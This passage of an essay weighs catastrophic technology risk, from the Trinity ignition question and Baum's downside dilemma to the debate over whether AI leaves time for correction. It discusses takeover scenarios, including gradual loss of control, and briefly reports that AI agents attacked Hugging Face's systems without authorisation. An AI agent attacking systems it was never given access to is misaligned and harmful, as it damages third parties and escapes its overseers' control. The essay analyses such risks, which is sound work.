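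Bostrom sorts such technologies by how they would lead to disaster. With a "type-0" vulnerability, the technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who use it devastate civilisation by accident. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. Type-0 is an extreme form of technical immaturity. It resembles the case of the Comet, except that nobody would be able to use an investigation's findings to prevent a later disaster.

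His example is the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, and wondered whether it could make nuclei in the air or the oceans fuse. If that fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who was to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered more calculations. They indicated that the reaction would die out, and the Trinity test of July 1945 confirmed it.

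Physicists overlooked a reaction when they designed Castle Bravo nine years later, and Bostrom suggests we were lucky that they made their mistake about that bomb and not about the atmosphere. The comparison is useful but not quite fair, because the designers of Castle Bravo wanted the most accurate figure possible, while those who studied the atmosphere made deliberately pessimistic assumptions to see whether a fire could spread even then. Pessimistic assumptions leave more room for error, but they don't protect against a reaction that nobody has thought of.

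The possibility of a mistake in a risk calculation matters whenever the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one report in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the chance of disaster is actually 1%. The real risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Having a second team check the result by another method might help, but calculating it to more decimal places would not.

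Whether Trinity would count as type-0 depends on why people went ahead. Bostrom reserves the term for bad luck, where even well-coordinated people would have decided to use the technology. He imagines that physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, which ten more years of study could confirm or rule out. They would surely have preferred to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. That would be a failure of coordination as well as a miscalculation. His purer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts all ordinary matter on Earth into "strange" matter. Analysts consider the chance of this negligible, provided their analysis has no hidden flaw.

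*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) also discusses Trinity, but focuses more on the decision than the accident. In a great downside dilemma, a technology would greatly improve human life if it worked but might destroy civilisation if it failed. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy, comfortable person would refuse, but a sick person who can't afford treatment might play because she has less to lose and more to gain.

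In numbers, suppose that success brings a benefit *B*, disaster causes a loss *L*, and the chance of disaster is *p*. The gamble is worth taking on average only if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If losing civilisation is a million times as bad as the benefit is good, *p* has to be below about one in a million. Someone who includes all future generations in *L* will demand a much smaller *p*, and someone who expects civilisation to collapse without the technology will accept a larger one. Baum gives the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly while people were already struggling. Whether that risk is worth taking depends largely on how hot the planet would otherwise become.

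The physicists' report on atmospheric ignition found no reason to expect a fire to spread, but it ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Baum presents this as a doubt that the physicists set aside before the test. But the surviving report dates from August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test, so its closing words are better evidence that some uncertainty remained afterwards than of what people thought on the day. Germany had also surrendered two months before the test, so the fear that had best justified hurrying no longer applied. Besides testing the bomb or giving it up for good, the physicists could therefore have spent a few more months on the calculation, though the delay would have somewhat hindered the war against Japan.

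### Will powerful AI leave time for correction?

Baum counts artificial general intelligence among the technologies that pose this dilemma. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the *invention* of a method, such as the language model, from *innovation*, the products companies build with it. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use. Diffusion may take far longer than invention because it can require new laws, habits and ways of running an organisation. In slides of the same title, Narayanan sees speed limits at every stage and expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades.

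Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable too suddenly for anyone to react. If they are right, AI will be more like electricity than like Torres's button. A hospital might first let a system suggest doses, then let it adjust them within narrow limits, and find most of the problems before giving it more power.

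Hospitals are not always so careful. Hundreds in the United States adopted the software company Epic's alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers knew how well it worked. In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that it missed about two thirds of the cases. It was still possible to test and correct the alarm, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends most on that possibility.

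The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses slow adoption to support a forecast about jobs, but its answer to deliberate misuse is resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society. Relying on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle, it argues, because everything then depends on a single barrier. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to take harsher measures that work less well. Calling AI "normal" therefore doesn't mean it is harmless or self-correcting. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that this view gives no reason to oppose laws against AI's present harms, such as deepfakes.

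Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much less confident in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which the heroine wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei doubts whether our institutions "possess the maturity to wield" such power.

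According to Quartz, Amodei's essay reaches the uncomfortable conclusion that the prize is too great for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. That would weaken two of the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because companies would turn inventions into products faster and customers would feel pressure to adopt them. Amodei runs one of the companies in the race, which gives him good information about what is coming and a commercial interest in people believing that his product will soon be immensely powerful.

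*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a change can be slow and still be different in kind. Gradual adoption would not help much if people were gradually giving up control over decisions and could not later regain it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, develop a similar worry more cautiously. They grant that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine learned to manage their hazards, but argue that this shows only that improvement is possible, not that it will be fast enough. They describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. Suppose AI gains ten dangerous abilities a year and safety teams learn to control eight. Safety then improves every year, but the number of uncontrolled abilities still grows by two. These figures have to be invented because, as they admit, nobody has a common scale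 for measuring AI's abilities and people's control over them.

Their analysis also gives reasons to temper alarm. Showing that AI could cause a disaster does not show that it could kill everyone, because people live in many places under very different conditions, and some would probably adapt. Every step from the first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence, including the failure of each safeguard. Torres's button leaves out all these steps. But Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route to permanent loss without an accident, in which people hand over decisions one by one, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take back control. They assign no probability to any of this.

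The two sides disagree about whether AI can do great harm only after people have given it a large role. If that is true, slow adoption means that small failures will come before large ones, with time to learn from them. If AI can do great harm through capability alone, or if competition makes people hand over that role too quickly, the first large failure may come without useful warning.

The agent incidents of 2026 count against the strictest version of this premise, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though it had not given them any role on its systems. But the incidents look like the early, survivable failures that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since people noticed them, limited the damage and could investigate. They are equally compatible with Amodei's fears, which concern systems more powerful than those that existed when he wrote. A few more years of small failures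 would therefore not settle the dispute unless AI systems had by then become as capable as the ones he describes.
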